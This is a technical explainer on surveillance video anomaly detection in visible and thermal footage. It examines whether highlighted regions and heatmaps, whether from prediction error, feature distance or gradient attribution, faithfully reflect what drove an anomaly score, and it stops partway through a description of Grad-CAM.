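# Localisation and attention maps as explanations of anomaly alerts in visible and infrared video

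## What an anomaly score is and what a highlighted region claims

Video anomaly detection is the automatic search of video for events that are unusual for a scene, such as a person entering a restricted area or a vehicle driving against the traffic. It is mainly used in surveillance, where there are far more cameras than people to watch them. A model called the detector gives each frame or short clip a score for how unusual it is. Many systems also overlay a box or coloured heatmap on the part of the picture where the anomaly is supposed to be.

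Suppose a thermal camera watches the fence around a depot. The detector's anomaly score jumps and an alert sounds in the control room. The operator, who decides how to respond to alerts, sees a box around a man beside the fence. The box may not explain the alert, although it appears to. To see why, one has to know what the camera recorded, how the detector produced the score and what drew the box.

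### What the cameras record

An ordinary surveillance camera records visible light, mostly sunlight or lamplight reflected by objects in the scene. Engineers call this electro-optical (EO) video to distinguish it from infrared (IR) video, which records wavelengths longer than the eye can see. Axis' *Intelligent Network Video*, a handbook on surveillance systems, divides the relevant part of the infrared range into short-wave (1.4 to 3 micrometres), mid-wave (3 to 8) and long-wave (8 to 15).

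A thermal camera is an infrared camera that passively captures the radiation emitted by all objects above absolute zero (Gade and Moeslund, *Thermal Cameras and Applications*, 2014). Objects near room temperature emit most strongly at about 9 micrometres (Laser Focus World, *LWIR cameras are the powerhouse behind thermal imaging*, 2020), and the sun emits little at such wavelengths. The camera therefore needs no lamp. A man on cold ground shows up bright in total darkness, but the colour of his jacket and the print on it do not show up.

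Many security cameras also have a night mode that records reflected infrared, often from a lamp on the camera, as a greyscale picture. This is infrared video but not thermal video, and results obtained on one may not hold for the other.

### From score to alert

The anomaly score is the number the detector outputs. The system raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold, say 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) reported a false alarm rate of 1.9 percent on normal videos at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 27.2 and 3.1 percent for two earlier methods. If these are percentages of frames, the lowest rate amounts to about 27 minutes of false alarms a day from a camera that records only normal activity.

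An anomaly score has no natural unit, so 0.8 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The meaning of a high score depends mostly on how the detector was trained.

In one-class training the detector learns from normal video only, and anything unlike that video should score high. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. After training on normal pictures, it rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as the score. Another design stores examples of normal activity from each part of the scene. *EVAL* (Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller, 2022) scores a new stretch of video by its distance from the nearest stored example from the same place. It defines an anomaly as a region of the video that differs significantly from all the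 normal video of that region, so a car that is normal on the road is anomalous on the pavement.

A high one-class score thus means that the input differs from the training footage, whatever the cause. In *Detecting Anomalies Reliably in Long-term Surveillance Systems*, Liu, Nikolov and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on February images from a thermal camera overlooking a harbour front, then ran them on images from August, January and April. Contrast, illumination and the ripples on the water had changed. Such changes can push the error for ordinary frames over the threshold, and the fluctuations can hide a real event.

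Weakly supervised training uses anomalous videos as well, but the labels state only whether a whole video contains an anomaly, not when or where. Sultani and colleagues introduced the approach to video anomaly detection along with UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of event such as burglary, fighting and road accidents. They cut each video into 32 segments, took the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video and the highest-scoring segment of a normal one, and penalised the network whenever the gap between the two was too small:

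loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the anomalous video + highest score in the normal video)

If the highest segment score is 0.7 in the anomalous video and 0.4 in the normal one, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the 0.7 up and the 0.4 down. Two further terms keep the scores smooth over time and keep most segment scores in the anomalous video low. The procedure doesn't check that the top segment contains the burglary, so the network can raise the score for anything that appears more often in the anomalous videos. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives smoke and motion as examples.

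So a high score from a weakly supervised detector means something closer to "like the videos that people labelled anomalous". In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) give the example of a boxing match, where a fight in the ring is normal and a fight in the audience is not. A detector that has learned to detect fighting will tend to flag both. They also ran VERA, a weakly supervised system built on a vision-language model, on Street Scene, a set of videos from one fixed camera with anomalies such as jaywalking and illegal parking. VERA does well on UCF-Crime, but it labelled every frame of Street Scene normal, even though its training had included all the anomalous videos in the test. For a single fence line, this counts in favour of one-class training, although that approach is subject to the seasonal drift that Liu and colleagues describe.

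### Two measures, AUC and IoU

The usual measure of a detector is frame-level AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalous frames caught against the share of normal frames wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. AUC is also the probability that a random anomalous frame scores higher than a random normal frame, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

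In six example frames from the fence camera, the two with an intruder score 0.9 and 0.6, and the four empty ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. There are eight ways to pair an intruder frame with an empty one, and the intruder frame scores higher in seven of them, so AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.5 would catch both intruder frames and raise one false alarm. A good AUC does not guarantee a good threshold, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were halved, AUC would still be 0.875, but the highest score would be 0.45 and the same threshold would raise no alerts.

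A detector can have a high AUC without being able to tell when an event happens. Researchers normally pool the frames of all test videos before pairing anomalous frames with normal ones. Suppose that one camera supplies four frames, two of them with an intruder, and the detector gives all four a score of 0.8, while a second camera supplies eight empty frames that all score 0.1. Of the 20 pairs, 16 are right and 4 are ties, so the detector gets an AUC of 0.9 even though it cannot distinguish the intruder's frames from the empty ones beside them. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, found the same problem on four standard benchmarks. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the pairs came from the same video, and the best classifier that gave every frame of a video one constant score still reached an AUC between 81 and 97 percent, depending on the benchmark. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in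 *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, recommend supplementing the pooled figure with the AUC within each video, which is the relevant figure for someone watching one fence.

AUC also does not measure location within the frame. The common measure for that is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the man is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, its area is 4,000 pixels. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels to the right, shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so IoU is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. A predicted box 80 pixels wide and 200 high that contains the whole true box has an IoU of 4,000/16,000, or 0.25, even though an operator would find the man in it at once.

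A detector can score well on detecting anomalies but much lower on locating them. The detector in *Localizing to Debias* (Abdulaziz, Al-Abri and colleagues, 2026) reached an AUC of 88.5 percent on UCF-Crime and a mean IoU of 29.9 percent. Mumcu and colleagues counted 46 papers on video anomaly detection at five major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and only 5 of them tested whether the detector found the right place.

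### Three claims in one box

An operator who sees the box by the fence can take it to mean that the event is there, that the anomaly score depended on that region, or that she should look there. Designers usually intend all three, but each can be true without the others.

In the depot example, suppose the detector is a one-class model trained on summer footage. Tonight the ground is frozen, colder than anything in that footage. It fills the lower half of the picture and has raised the score to 0.8. The man is at the left end of the fence. The operator spotted him a minute ago and sent a guard, who is now standing next to him. The operator now needs to watch the gate on the right, which is the man's only way out and where nothing has happened yet.

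A box around the man would mark the event correctly, but the score did not depend on him, and the operator would gain nothing from the box because she already has him in view. A box around the frozen ground would correctly show what the score depended on, but it would miss the event and waste her time. A box around the gate would direct her to where she needs to look, although the gate is not the event and did not affect the score.

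It is easy to create the mismatch between the man and the score by accident, simply by having the detector score the whole frame while a separate person-finding program draws the box. IoU would not reveal the mismatch, because the box fits the man perfectly. Testing what the score depended on requires changing the picture and running the detector again. If the score stays at 0.78 with the man painted out, and drops to 0.3 with the man left in and summer ground put under him, then the ground raised the alert. Real detectors do respond to properties of the picture other than an anomaly. On footage with no anomaly, every detector that Abdulaziz and Bondarev examined tended to score greyscale video, which in their data means infrared or night-time recording, higher than colour video.

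Researchers distinguish a map's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the score depended on, from its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a person would mark as the anomaly. The box around the man is plausible but unfaithful. A cue is a mark that draws the eye to a place, whether or not it explains anything. A box around the gate would be only a cue.

The literature often conflates what is important to a model with what is abnormal. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos*, a survey by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), describes attention maps as showing the places a model treats as more important, then says that the bright areas "therefore indicate more abnormality". This does not follow, because a network can give great weight to a patch of frozen ground that contains nothing abnormal in the sense an operator cares about.

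### Who needs which claim

How much a false claim matters depends on what the operator is using the overlay for. One of the operator's several jobs is to find the event in the picture, which is easy when a single warm figure stands against an empty fence but can be hard in a crowded scene. Mumcu and colleagues give this difficulty as a main reason for marking anomalies at all, since an alert about a busy street may leave the operator with no idea which of many activities triggered it. They argue from the operator's situation and did not test operators.

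The operator also has to verify the alert by deciding whether anything is really wrong. A box in the right place may speed this up, but a misplaced one can lead her to dismiss a real event, for instance if it surrounds a fox while a man stands outside it. What the score depended on matters little for finding and verifying an event, provided the box is where the event is.

If an operator wants to know the reason for an alert, however, a box that does not reflect the score gives her a false answer. It also misleads her about when to trust the detector, which she learns over many alerts. If she could see that frozen ground triggers the detector, she would know to doubt it on cold nights, and also to worry that a real intruder might go unnoticed among the false alarms. A box that always lands on the nearest person hides this pattern and makes the detector look better than it is, because alerts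 seem justified whenever a person happens to be in view.

An engineer looking for faults before the system goes into service has no emergency to deal with, can run the detector on thousands of clips, and can alter the images to see how the score changes. A heatmap that highlights frozen ground is of no use to an operator handling an alert, but it points the engineer to a gap in the training footage while there is still time to collect some from the winter. Only experiments with operators can show whether an overlay makes them faster or more accurate.

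## Maps that are part of the score: prediction error, feature distance and scored regions

Some detectors compute a value for every pixel or region of a frame, then combine these values into a single anomaly score using a pooling rule such as a sum, an average or a maximum. That score can raise an alert, and the local values can be displayed as a heatmap. The heatmap has an advantage over a box from a separate person-detection program, because it shows the values from which the detector calculated the score.

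A map that is part of the score can still mislead the person reading it. Depending on the rule that pools local values into the score, the brightest spot may account for all of the score or very little of it. The local values can be errors in predicting the next frame, differences between the features two networks compute for the same image, or distances from stored examples of normal activity. The detectors described here were tested on visible-light video or still photographs of manufactured products, not on thermal video.

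### Next-frame prediction error

A network trained on normal video can predict the next frame from the few before it, rather than reconstruct a frame as an autoencoder does. Here too, a large error suggests that something new has happened. The detector in *Discrete neural representations for explainable anomaly detection* (Szymanowicz, Charles and Cipolla, 2021) uses a network that takes five consecutive frames and predicts the sixth. It then squares the difference between the predicted and real frames at each pixel. These squared errors form the heatmap, which is dark blue where the prediction was right and light green where it was far off. The anomaly score is the L2 norm of the error over the whole frame. This is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so it ranks frames in the same order as the sum itself.

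The method fails if the network predicts a bicycle well even though the training video contained none. To make that less likely, the researchers put a codebook, a list of 256 vectors learned from normal video, in the middle of the network. The network compresses the frames into vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest one in the codebook, and builds its prediction from the replacements. A version that rebuilt the current frame instead of predicting the next one rendered a truck as person-like blobs and cyclists as pedestrians, so the truck and the bicycles left large errors.

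However, the codebook made little difference to prediction. On UCSD Ped2, footage of a campus walkway where cyclists and vehicles count as anomalies, it raised frame-level AUC from 88.1 to 89.2 percent. On CUHK Avenue, campus footage in which people run or throw things, it raised AUC from 87.9 to 88.3 percent. Switching from rebuilding to predicting, with the codebook in place, made a much larger difference, raising AUC from 66.7 to 89.2 percent on Ped2 and from 81.5 to 88.3 percent on Avenue. Szymanowicz and colleagues suggest that the codebook helped prediction less because the predicting network has extra connections that carry detail around the codebook.

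The error map shows where the prediction failed but not what was there. To identify that, the system runs two existing recognition models on the real frame. Faster R-CNN finds and names objects, and SlowFast names actions. The system adds up the error inside each of the models' boxes and reports the names on the boxes with the most error, such as "bicycle, ride a bicycle".

These names do not affect the score. If the object model misses the bicycle, the system still raises an alert but does not name the object. Szymanowicz and colleagues consider this an advantage over designs that must detect an object before scoring it, since anomalous objects are often blurred, oddly placed or of a kind the object model was not trained to recognise. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists the detector as intrinsically interpretable but describes the naming as post hoc. Both descriptions fit because the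 map is part of the score and the names are added afterwards.

Adding up error also favours large boxes. Suppose a thrown bag covers 100 pixels with an error of 0.5 each, while a passing bus covers 10,000 pixels with an error of 0.01 each. The errors sum to 50 in the bag's box and 100 in the bus's box, so the system reports the bus.

Singh and colleagues also object that prediction error does not show which aspect of the video was hard to predict. A man may be unusual because of his speed, his direction or the bicycle he is riding, and the green patch looks much the same in each case.

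### How much of the score a bright spot supplies

If a frame has a patch of 50 pixels with an error of 0.8 each and 10,000 background pixels with an error of 0.01 each, the patch adds 40 to a summed score and the background adds 100. The patch supplies only 29 percent of the total of 140, but an operator would take it for the reason for the alert because it is 80 times as bright as its surroundings on the heatmap. With a threshold of 90, the background alone would have raised the alert.

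If the detector takes the maximum instead, the score is 0.8 and comes entirely from the patch. Painting out the patch, so that its pixels have the same small error as the background, lowers the sum from 140 to 100.5 and the maximum from 0.8 to 0.01. The original heatmap is the same under both pooling rules, but whether its bright spot is the reason for the score depends on the rule, which the operator cannot see.

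An average behaves like a sum here, since it only divides both parts by the number of pixels. Averages are common. *Robust Unsupervised Video Anomaly Detection by Multi-Path Frame Prediction* (2020) takes the mean squared error over all pixels and converts it into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels that is high when the prediction is good:

PSNR = 10 × log10(highest possible pixel value² / mean squared error)

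It then rescales the result within each video:

score = 1 − (PSNR − lowest PSNR in the video) / (highest PSNR in the video − lowest PSNR in the video)

The worst-predicted frame of every video therefore scores 1, even when nothing has happened. On a quiet night when PSNR stays between 38 and 40 decibels, the frame at 38 still gets the top score. That score depends partly on the other frames from the night, so a heatmap of the one frame cannot fully explain it.

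Summing or averaging errors over all pixels can miss an event in a small part of the image, as Nguyen and Meunier (2019) note in *Anomaly Detection in Video Sequence with Appearance-Motion Correspondence*. The maximum error is more sensitive to small events, but a single faulty pixel can control it. Their method uses a rule between the two. The network takes one frame, rebuilds it, and predicts how each part of it will move. The detector then slides a square of 16 by 16 pixels over the frame, finds the position with the highest average motion error, and calculates the score from the motion and appearance errors in that square alone.

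The table applies three pooling rules to invented frames of 10,050 pixels. It assumes that the intruder's 50 pixels fit inside one square.

| Frame | Sum | Maximum | Highest 16 × 16 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder: 50 pixels at 0.8, the rest at 0.01 | 140 | 0.80 | 0.164 |
| Empty scene, light slightly changed: all pixels at 0.02 | 201 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Empty scene, one faulty pixel at 0.9, the rest at 0.01 | 101 | 0.90 | 0.013 |

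The sum ranks a slight change of light above the intruder, and the maximum ranks a faulty pixel above him. The average over a small square ranks him first, and his pixels account for 95 percent of the error in that square. The right size for the square depends on how large people appear in the picture, so an engineer would have to set it for each camera.

Summing errors over the frame has side effects in real footage. *Anomaly Detection in Video Using Predictive Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016) found that events near the camera disturbed the score more than the same events far away, because they fill more of the frame. In a crowd, the small errors from many normal people can add up to as much as the error from one abnormal object. *Object Class Aware Video Anomaly Detection through Image Translation* (2022) reduces this problem by shrinking and then regrowing the bright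 areas of the map, which deletes the scattered specks that normal objects leave and keeps the solid blobs of abnormal ones. *Leveraging Trajectory Prediction for Pedestrian Video Anomaly Detection* (2022) computes one error for each pedestrian and uses the highest as the frame's score, so a crowd of normal walkers cannot dilute or inflate it.

Many weakly supervised detectors also pool the features of the full frame before scoring, which mixes the anomaly with its background. *Region-VAD* (D'Amicantonio, 2026) selects a region first and scores only that region, while *Learning Where and When* (2026) scores each patch separately.

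### Differences between a teacher and a student

A detector that compares pixels reacts to anything that changes a pixel's value. A detector can instead compare features, the numbers that a network's inner layers use to describe each part of a picture. In a teacher-student design, a student network learns, from normal pictures only, to reproduce the features of a teacher network that has already been trained to describe pictures. The two networks' features nearly match on normal pictures but tend to differ on a scratch or a dent, because the student's training pictures contained no such defects.

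*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in ConVAD, a detector for still photographs of products such as hazelnuts and metal nuts. The student produces the heatmap, and the teacher is a concept bottleneck model. This kind of model first estimates whether each concept in a named list, such as "hole" or "uneven tone", is present, then calculates the probability of an anomaly from those estimates alone.

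At each position in each layer, ConVAD takes the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's features. It enlarges the result for each layer to the size of the photograph and averages over the layers:

heatmap = (1 / number of layers) × sum over layers of the enlarged squared differences

The visual score is the maximum of the heatmap, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no:

visual score = highest value in the heatmap

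visual verdict = 1 if the visual score is at or above the threshold, otherwise 0

Stropeni and colleagues set the threshold on a small set of separate pictures, at the value that gives the best F1. F1 is a single figure that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies that the detector catches. The last step brings in the probability from the concept model:

final score = the larger of the visual verdict and the concept probability

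Suppose the heatmap averages two layers, and the squared difference at a scratch is 0.9 in one layer and 0.5 in the other. The heatmap's value there is 0.7. If that is the highest value in the heatmap and the threshold is 0.6, the scratch makes both the visual verdict and the final score 1, whatever the concept model outputs.

Now suppose the highest value is 0.55. The visual score depends only on this maximum, at the bright spot on the scratch, but a later step removes that score from the result. The visual verdict is 0, and the final score equals the concept probability, say 0.8. The inspector sees a high score beside a heatmap with a bright spot on the scratch, although the heatmap did not contribute to the score.

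Stropeni and colleagues report that the concept model determines 88 to 91 percent of the final predictions, depending on how many real anomalies were available for training. For most pictures, therefore, the ranked list of concepts that ConVAD also displays explains the score better than the heatmap does. ConVAD calculates each concept's contribution by multiplying its estimated presence by its weight in the final step.

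The concept branch mostly determined the combined result, even though the visual branch, which produces the heatmap, was the better detector when training included no real anomalies. In that setting, the visual branch alone reached an AUC of 0.90 over whole pictures, the concept branch 0.77 and the combination 0.81. Other ways of combining the two gave a higher AUC but agreed less often with the concept branch, so the researchers accepted lower accuracy to keep the result based mainly on the concepts.

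### Distance from the nearest normal example in the same place

*EVAL*, the detector in which Singh and colleagues store examples of normal activity for each part of a scene, can also report what is unusual about an event. It divides the video into square windows about as wide as a person is tall and ten frames long, with neighbouring windows overlapping by half. Five networks describe the contents of each window:

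- which of eight kinds of object it contains (person, car, cyclist, dog, tree, house, skyscraper or bridge)
- what share of the pixels moves in each of 12 directions
- how fast they move in each direction
- what share of the pixels is still
- whether anything moves at all

The networks learn these tasks once, from other footage. Setting up EVAL for a new camera requires only normal video from that camera, with no further training. At each window position, the detector stores a description if it is more than 1.5 units from every description already stored there. On Ped2, this leaves about 13 descriptions per position.

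To score a new window, EVAL measures its distance from each example stored for that position:

distance = appearance difference / A + direction difference / B + speed difference / C + stillness difference / D

The constants A to D scale the four terms to a maximum of about 1 each. The anomaly score is the smallest of the distances. EVAL assigns that score to every pixel in the window, and where windows overlap, each pixel keeps its highest score.

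One of the paper's examples is a jaywalker in Street Scene. The stored examples for that part of the road are mostly cars, or objects the network could not classify, moving down and to the right. The jaywalker's window contains a person moving right at moderate speed. Its nearest stored example is an unknown object moving quickly down and to the right. The distance between the two is 2.08, above a threshold of 1.8 that works well across the test footage. EVAL displays both descriptions side by side on what the paper calls an instrument panel, and the difference between them is the reason for the alert.

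Since the distance is a sum of four terms, an engineer could split it exactly. Suppose the 2.08 consists of 0.9 for appearance, 0.6 for direction, 0.5 for speed and 0.08 for stillness. Without the difference in direction, the distance would be at most 1.48 and there would be no alert. The panel does not show this split, so the viewer has to judge by eye which difference mattered.

EVAL scores each window separately, so the background cannot outweigh a bright spot elsewhere in the frame. The way it combines overlapping windows still affects the outline of the marked region. EVAL gives each pixel the highest score of any window containing it, while *Street Scene* (2019), which introduced the footage of that name and an earlier detector of this type, averages the scores. If a pixel lies in four windows that score 2.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, its maximum is 2.0 and its average is 0.8, so at a threshold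 of 1.8 only EVAL would mark it. Taking the maximum makes a small event harder to miss, but it also marks the ground around the person.

EVAL keeps separate examples for each position, so it can flag a person walking on one patch of grass even if people often walk on another. None of the recent conference papers that Mumcu and colleagues surveyed built a model of this kind. The approach suits any fixed camera, but EVAL's networks were trained on colour images and would need retraining for thermal video.

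Searching for the nearest example also does not account for how often something happened. One cyclist on the pavement in the training footage is enough to make later cyclists there look normal. Prediction tends to make the opposite error. At a subway entrance, Nguyen and Meunier's detector raised a false alarm over a passenger who did not move towards the train as predicted. The network had made that prediction because most people at that spot in the training footage had moved left, and it may have lost what it learned from those who moved right.

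### How accurate the stated reasons are

Testing explanations requires a record of the right answers. *X-MAN* (2021), an earlier paper from Szymanowicz's team, supplied labels for 22,722 anomalous frames from Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech, the last of which was filmed at 13 places. Each frame has one to five reasons for being anomalous, 40,618 in all. Of these, 22,640 concern actions such as running, 14,828 objects such as a bicycle, and 3,150 locations, such as a person being in a prohibited area.

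The paper also introduced a detector whose heatmap covers the features of an event instead of the picture. For each person-object pair, the detector records the kind of object, the interaction between the two and the size of the person's bounding box. The heatmap marks which of these features differs most from the closest normal event. It can therefore show that the kind of object is abnormal, but not where the object is in the frame.

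The metric is mean average precision (mAP). For each reason, the evaluator ranks the frames by the system's confidence that the reason applies, then scores the system by how near the top the correct frames are. Averaging these scores over all reasons gives rare reasons the same weight as common ones. A perfect system scores 100.

The later detector, which names regions of prediction error, reached an mAP of 67.2 on Ped2 and 11.9 on Avenue, compared with 41.6 and 6.82 for the earlier one. Szymanowicz and colleagues credit the gain only partly to better maps. They also credit a recognition model that uses several frames instead of one, and names that match the labels more closely.

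They then replaced the error map with the true outline of the anomaly, leaving out the location labels because their system cannot give a location as a reason. With the true outline, mAP was 69.7 on Ped2 and 15.1 on Avenue, compared with 67.2 and 13.4 for the error map. The weak point was therefore naming the reason, since even with the exact location the system seldom ranked the right reason highly on Avenue. Recognition models of the time had an average precision below 5 percent for actions such as throwing and pushing, and anomalies are by nature rare in training videos.

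The experiment also supports the maps, since it implies that the error is usually concentrated in the right box. It does not measure how much of the score came from that box. As the arithmetic for the 50-pixel patch shows, a map could get a perfect result on this test even if most of the score came from the background.

Singh and colleagues measured how well EVAL's marks matched the true regions, but not how often its explanations were right. On a scale from 0 to 100 that weighs correctly located anomalies against false alarms, EVAL scored 68.2 on Avenue and 24.3 on Street Scene. For the explanations, they give worked examples of what the panel can do. They also tested some of the networks behind the panel on separate pictures. The appearance network recognised 95.5 percent of people and 94.2 percent of cars but only 77.6 percent of cyclists, whom it can mistake for pedestrians when the rider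 hides the bicycle.

Some of the examples contain errors. In one, a car slows down in its proper lane, but the direction network estimates that it is moving backwards up the street, and EVAL raises a false alarm. An operator who compares the panel with the video could see the mistake at once. In another, EVAL mistakes a cyclist outside the bicycle lane for a person moving with the traffic. The distance is 1.59, which is below the threshold, so the event goes unreported. In a third, EVAL again labels a cyclist as a person, but correctly raises an alert because the unusual speed and direction give a distance of 2.47. The displayed attributes and the distance come from the same networks, so the panel can explain the score even when it misdescribes what is happening in the street.

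ConVAD is the only one of these systems whose developers asked people about the explanations. Stropeni and colleagues collected 582 responses from 32 participants, who saw a product, a prediction and an explanation, then judged whether the prediction was right and whether the explanation helped. In 73.5 percent of the responses to ConVAD, the participant found the explanation at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, compared with 60.7 and 33.2 percent for two systems that give written explanations. ConVAD's explanations seemed helpful but led to a wrong judgement in 3.1 percent of responses, compared with 11.7 and 18.4 percent for the other two. The participants saw the list of concepts and the heatmap together, so the result is weak evidence about the heatmap alone. Inspecting photographs of products such as hazelnuts is also very different from watching a fence.

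### Where the maps break

Networks trained to minimise squared error tend to produce blurry predictions. When a detector compares a blurry prediction with a sharp frame, every strong edge leaves some error, so a wire fence or a tree can appear bright on the map even when nothing has happened. Nguyen and Meunier add a training term that penalises lost sharpness. Blur in the real frame causes a different problem, because a running man may be too smeared for the recognition model to label even though the map marks him.

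When wind moves the camera by one pixel, every edge in the picture is slightly out of place. Suppose a bright post with a value of 0.9 stands against a dark background of 0.2, and its two sides are 200 pixels tall. The shift leaves a squared error of 0.49 in about 400 pixels, a total of 196, compared with 40 for the intruder's patch in the earlier example. Taking the maximum error instead of the sum would help little, because the error at each edge pixel is itself large.

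A sudden change of light, such as a passing cloud or a lamp, alters thousands of pixels at once and can raise a summed score without producing a bright spot on the heatmap. The heatmap may then draw attention to whatever happens to stand out slightly. Nguyen and Meunier tested their detector on video from a camera inside a train, where the light varied drastically, the camera shook, and moving passengers counted as anomalies. Its average precision was 0.490. In one frame the predicted motion was so noisy that the error map missed a passenger in the middle of the picture. They then dropped the motion prediction and compared each frame with its rebuilt version by structural similarity, which measures local patterns instead of single pixels. Average precision rose to 0.798. Because they made both changes at once, the gain can't be attributed to the new measure alone, but it suggests that much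 of the earlier error came from the conditions rather than the passengers.

When a guard is missing from a booth he should be in, there are no pixels to mark. A prediction network that receives five frames of the empty booth will correctly predict a sixth, so the error will be close to zero. EVAL will match the empty booth to a stored example if the guard ever stepped out during the normal footage.

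Sometimes an event is anomalous because part of it is missing. In *ComplexVAD*, Mumcu, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025) filmed a campus crossing and staged or captured 118 anomalies in which normal objects interact in abnormal ways. In one, a remote-controlled skateboard crosses the road without a rider. Their detector extends the use of stored examples to pairs of neighbouring objects and compares lone objects with a separate list, so it can treat a lone skateboard differently from one with a person on it. But it can only mark the skateboard, even though the anomaly is the absence of a rider.

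The prediction network of Szymanowicz and colleagues uses five frames at a time and EVAL uses ten, which is less than half a second of video at 25 frames a second. A man who walks up to the depot fence, leaves, and returns three times within the hour may look normal in every clip that short. Slow events are difficult to detect even within a single visit. Nguyen and Meunier's detector found 61 of 66 anomalous events at the subway entrance, with 18 false alarms, and the misses they illustrate are people stopping or loitering. They give two possible reasons. Their method looks for peaks in the score, which a slow change may not produce, and the training footage contained a loitering man.

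A longer memory would help with detection but would not fully fix the map. In another *ComplexVAD* event, a person puts a backpack down on the pavement and walks away. By the time this is clearly an anomaly, a heatmap could mark the backpack accurately, but the reason for the alert is that its owner left, and the owner may no longer be in the frame.

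## Maps computed after the score: gradients, masking and attention weights

Many detectors output only one score per clip, so an engineer who wants a heatmap has to compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the score. Some methods use gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Others hide parts of the picture and run the detector again. Some networks also compute attention weights while producing the score, and systems display maps of these weights as though they were attribution maps.

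Researchers developed and tested these methods mostly on networks that classify photographs, text or human actions in visible-light video, so the results may not carry over to anomaly detectors.

### When the score is saturated

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input value changes slightly. If a pixel's gradient is 3, raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. Masking makes a large change by covering a patch of the picture, and the drop in the score is the patch's importance.

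The two can disagree completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input x:

score = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A gradient map can miss the object that caused an alert if the score has levelled off. In a simple example, x is how strongly an intruder shows up at the depot fence, with 0 for no intruder and 2 for the man there tonight. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The score for tonight is 1, but its gradient is 0 because making the man slightly fainter or clearer doesn't change it, so a gradient map leaves him dark. Masking him sets x to 0 and lowers the score from 1 to 0, so masking attributes the whole score to him. Many detectors keep their output between 0 and 1 with a function that flattens near both ends, so a score of 0.99 can come with tiny gradients everywhere, even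 at the object that caused it.

Masking can miss the causes of a high score when each is sufficient on its own. If two men stand at the fence and either alone could push the score to 1, hiding one leaves the score at 1, so masking them one at a time gives both an importance of 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the map should explain, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

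attribution of pixel i = (pixel i − baseline pixel i) × average gradient for pixel i along the line

In the example with one man, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as with masking. With two men, each gets an attribution of 0.5.

A computer approximates the average by taking the gradient at evenly spaced steps. Five steps give 0.8 for the single man and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 percent.

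The attributions add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline. An engineer can therefore calculate one region's share of that difference, much as with a map of prediction errors that the detector sums. But there is more than one reasonable way to divide a score. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole score to the input that reached 1. Another method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

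The map from integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends one with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image for object recognition. A black frame is a poor baseline for a one-class detector, which may give it a high score because the normal footage contains nothing like it. It also hides dark objects. A man's black coat would get an attribution of 0 even if it caused the alert, because its pixels match the baseline.

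A frame of the empty scene is a more natural baseline, but the map depends on which empty frame is used. On the night when frozen ground pushed the score to 0.8, painting out the man left it at 0.78. With that night's empty frame as the baseline, the map has only 0.02 to distribute and assigns all of it to the man, since nothing else in the picture differs. An empty summer frame with a score of 0.1 leaves 0.7 to distribute, and the ground can receive most of that. Both maps are correct for their baselines. If the display rescales each map to its own maximum, the man will look as important in the first map as the ground does in the second.

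On video, integrated gradients gives every pixel of every frame an attribution, which means about 200,000 attributions for a clip of 16 frames, each 112 pixels square. The map shows where the score arose, and adding up the attributions within each frame shows when. If the baseline is one empty frame repeated 16 times, it contains neither the intruder nor any movement, so the map includes the effects of both. Each clip takes 20 to 300 passes through the network. The formula does not link a pixel to the same place in the next frame, so any speckle in the map can flicker. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe maps of raw gradients as typically noisy, and integrated gradients as one way to reduce the noise.

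### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with larger units than pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, gives each one a weight, and adds them up:

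weight of a feature map = average, over all its cells, of the gradient of the score with respect to the cell

heatmap = max(0, sum over feature maps of weight × feature map)

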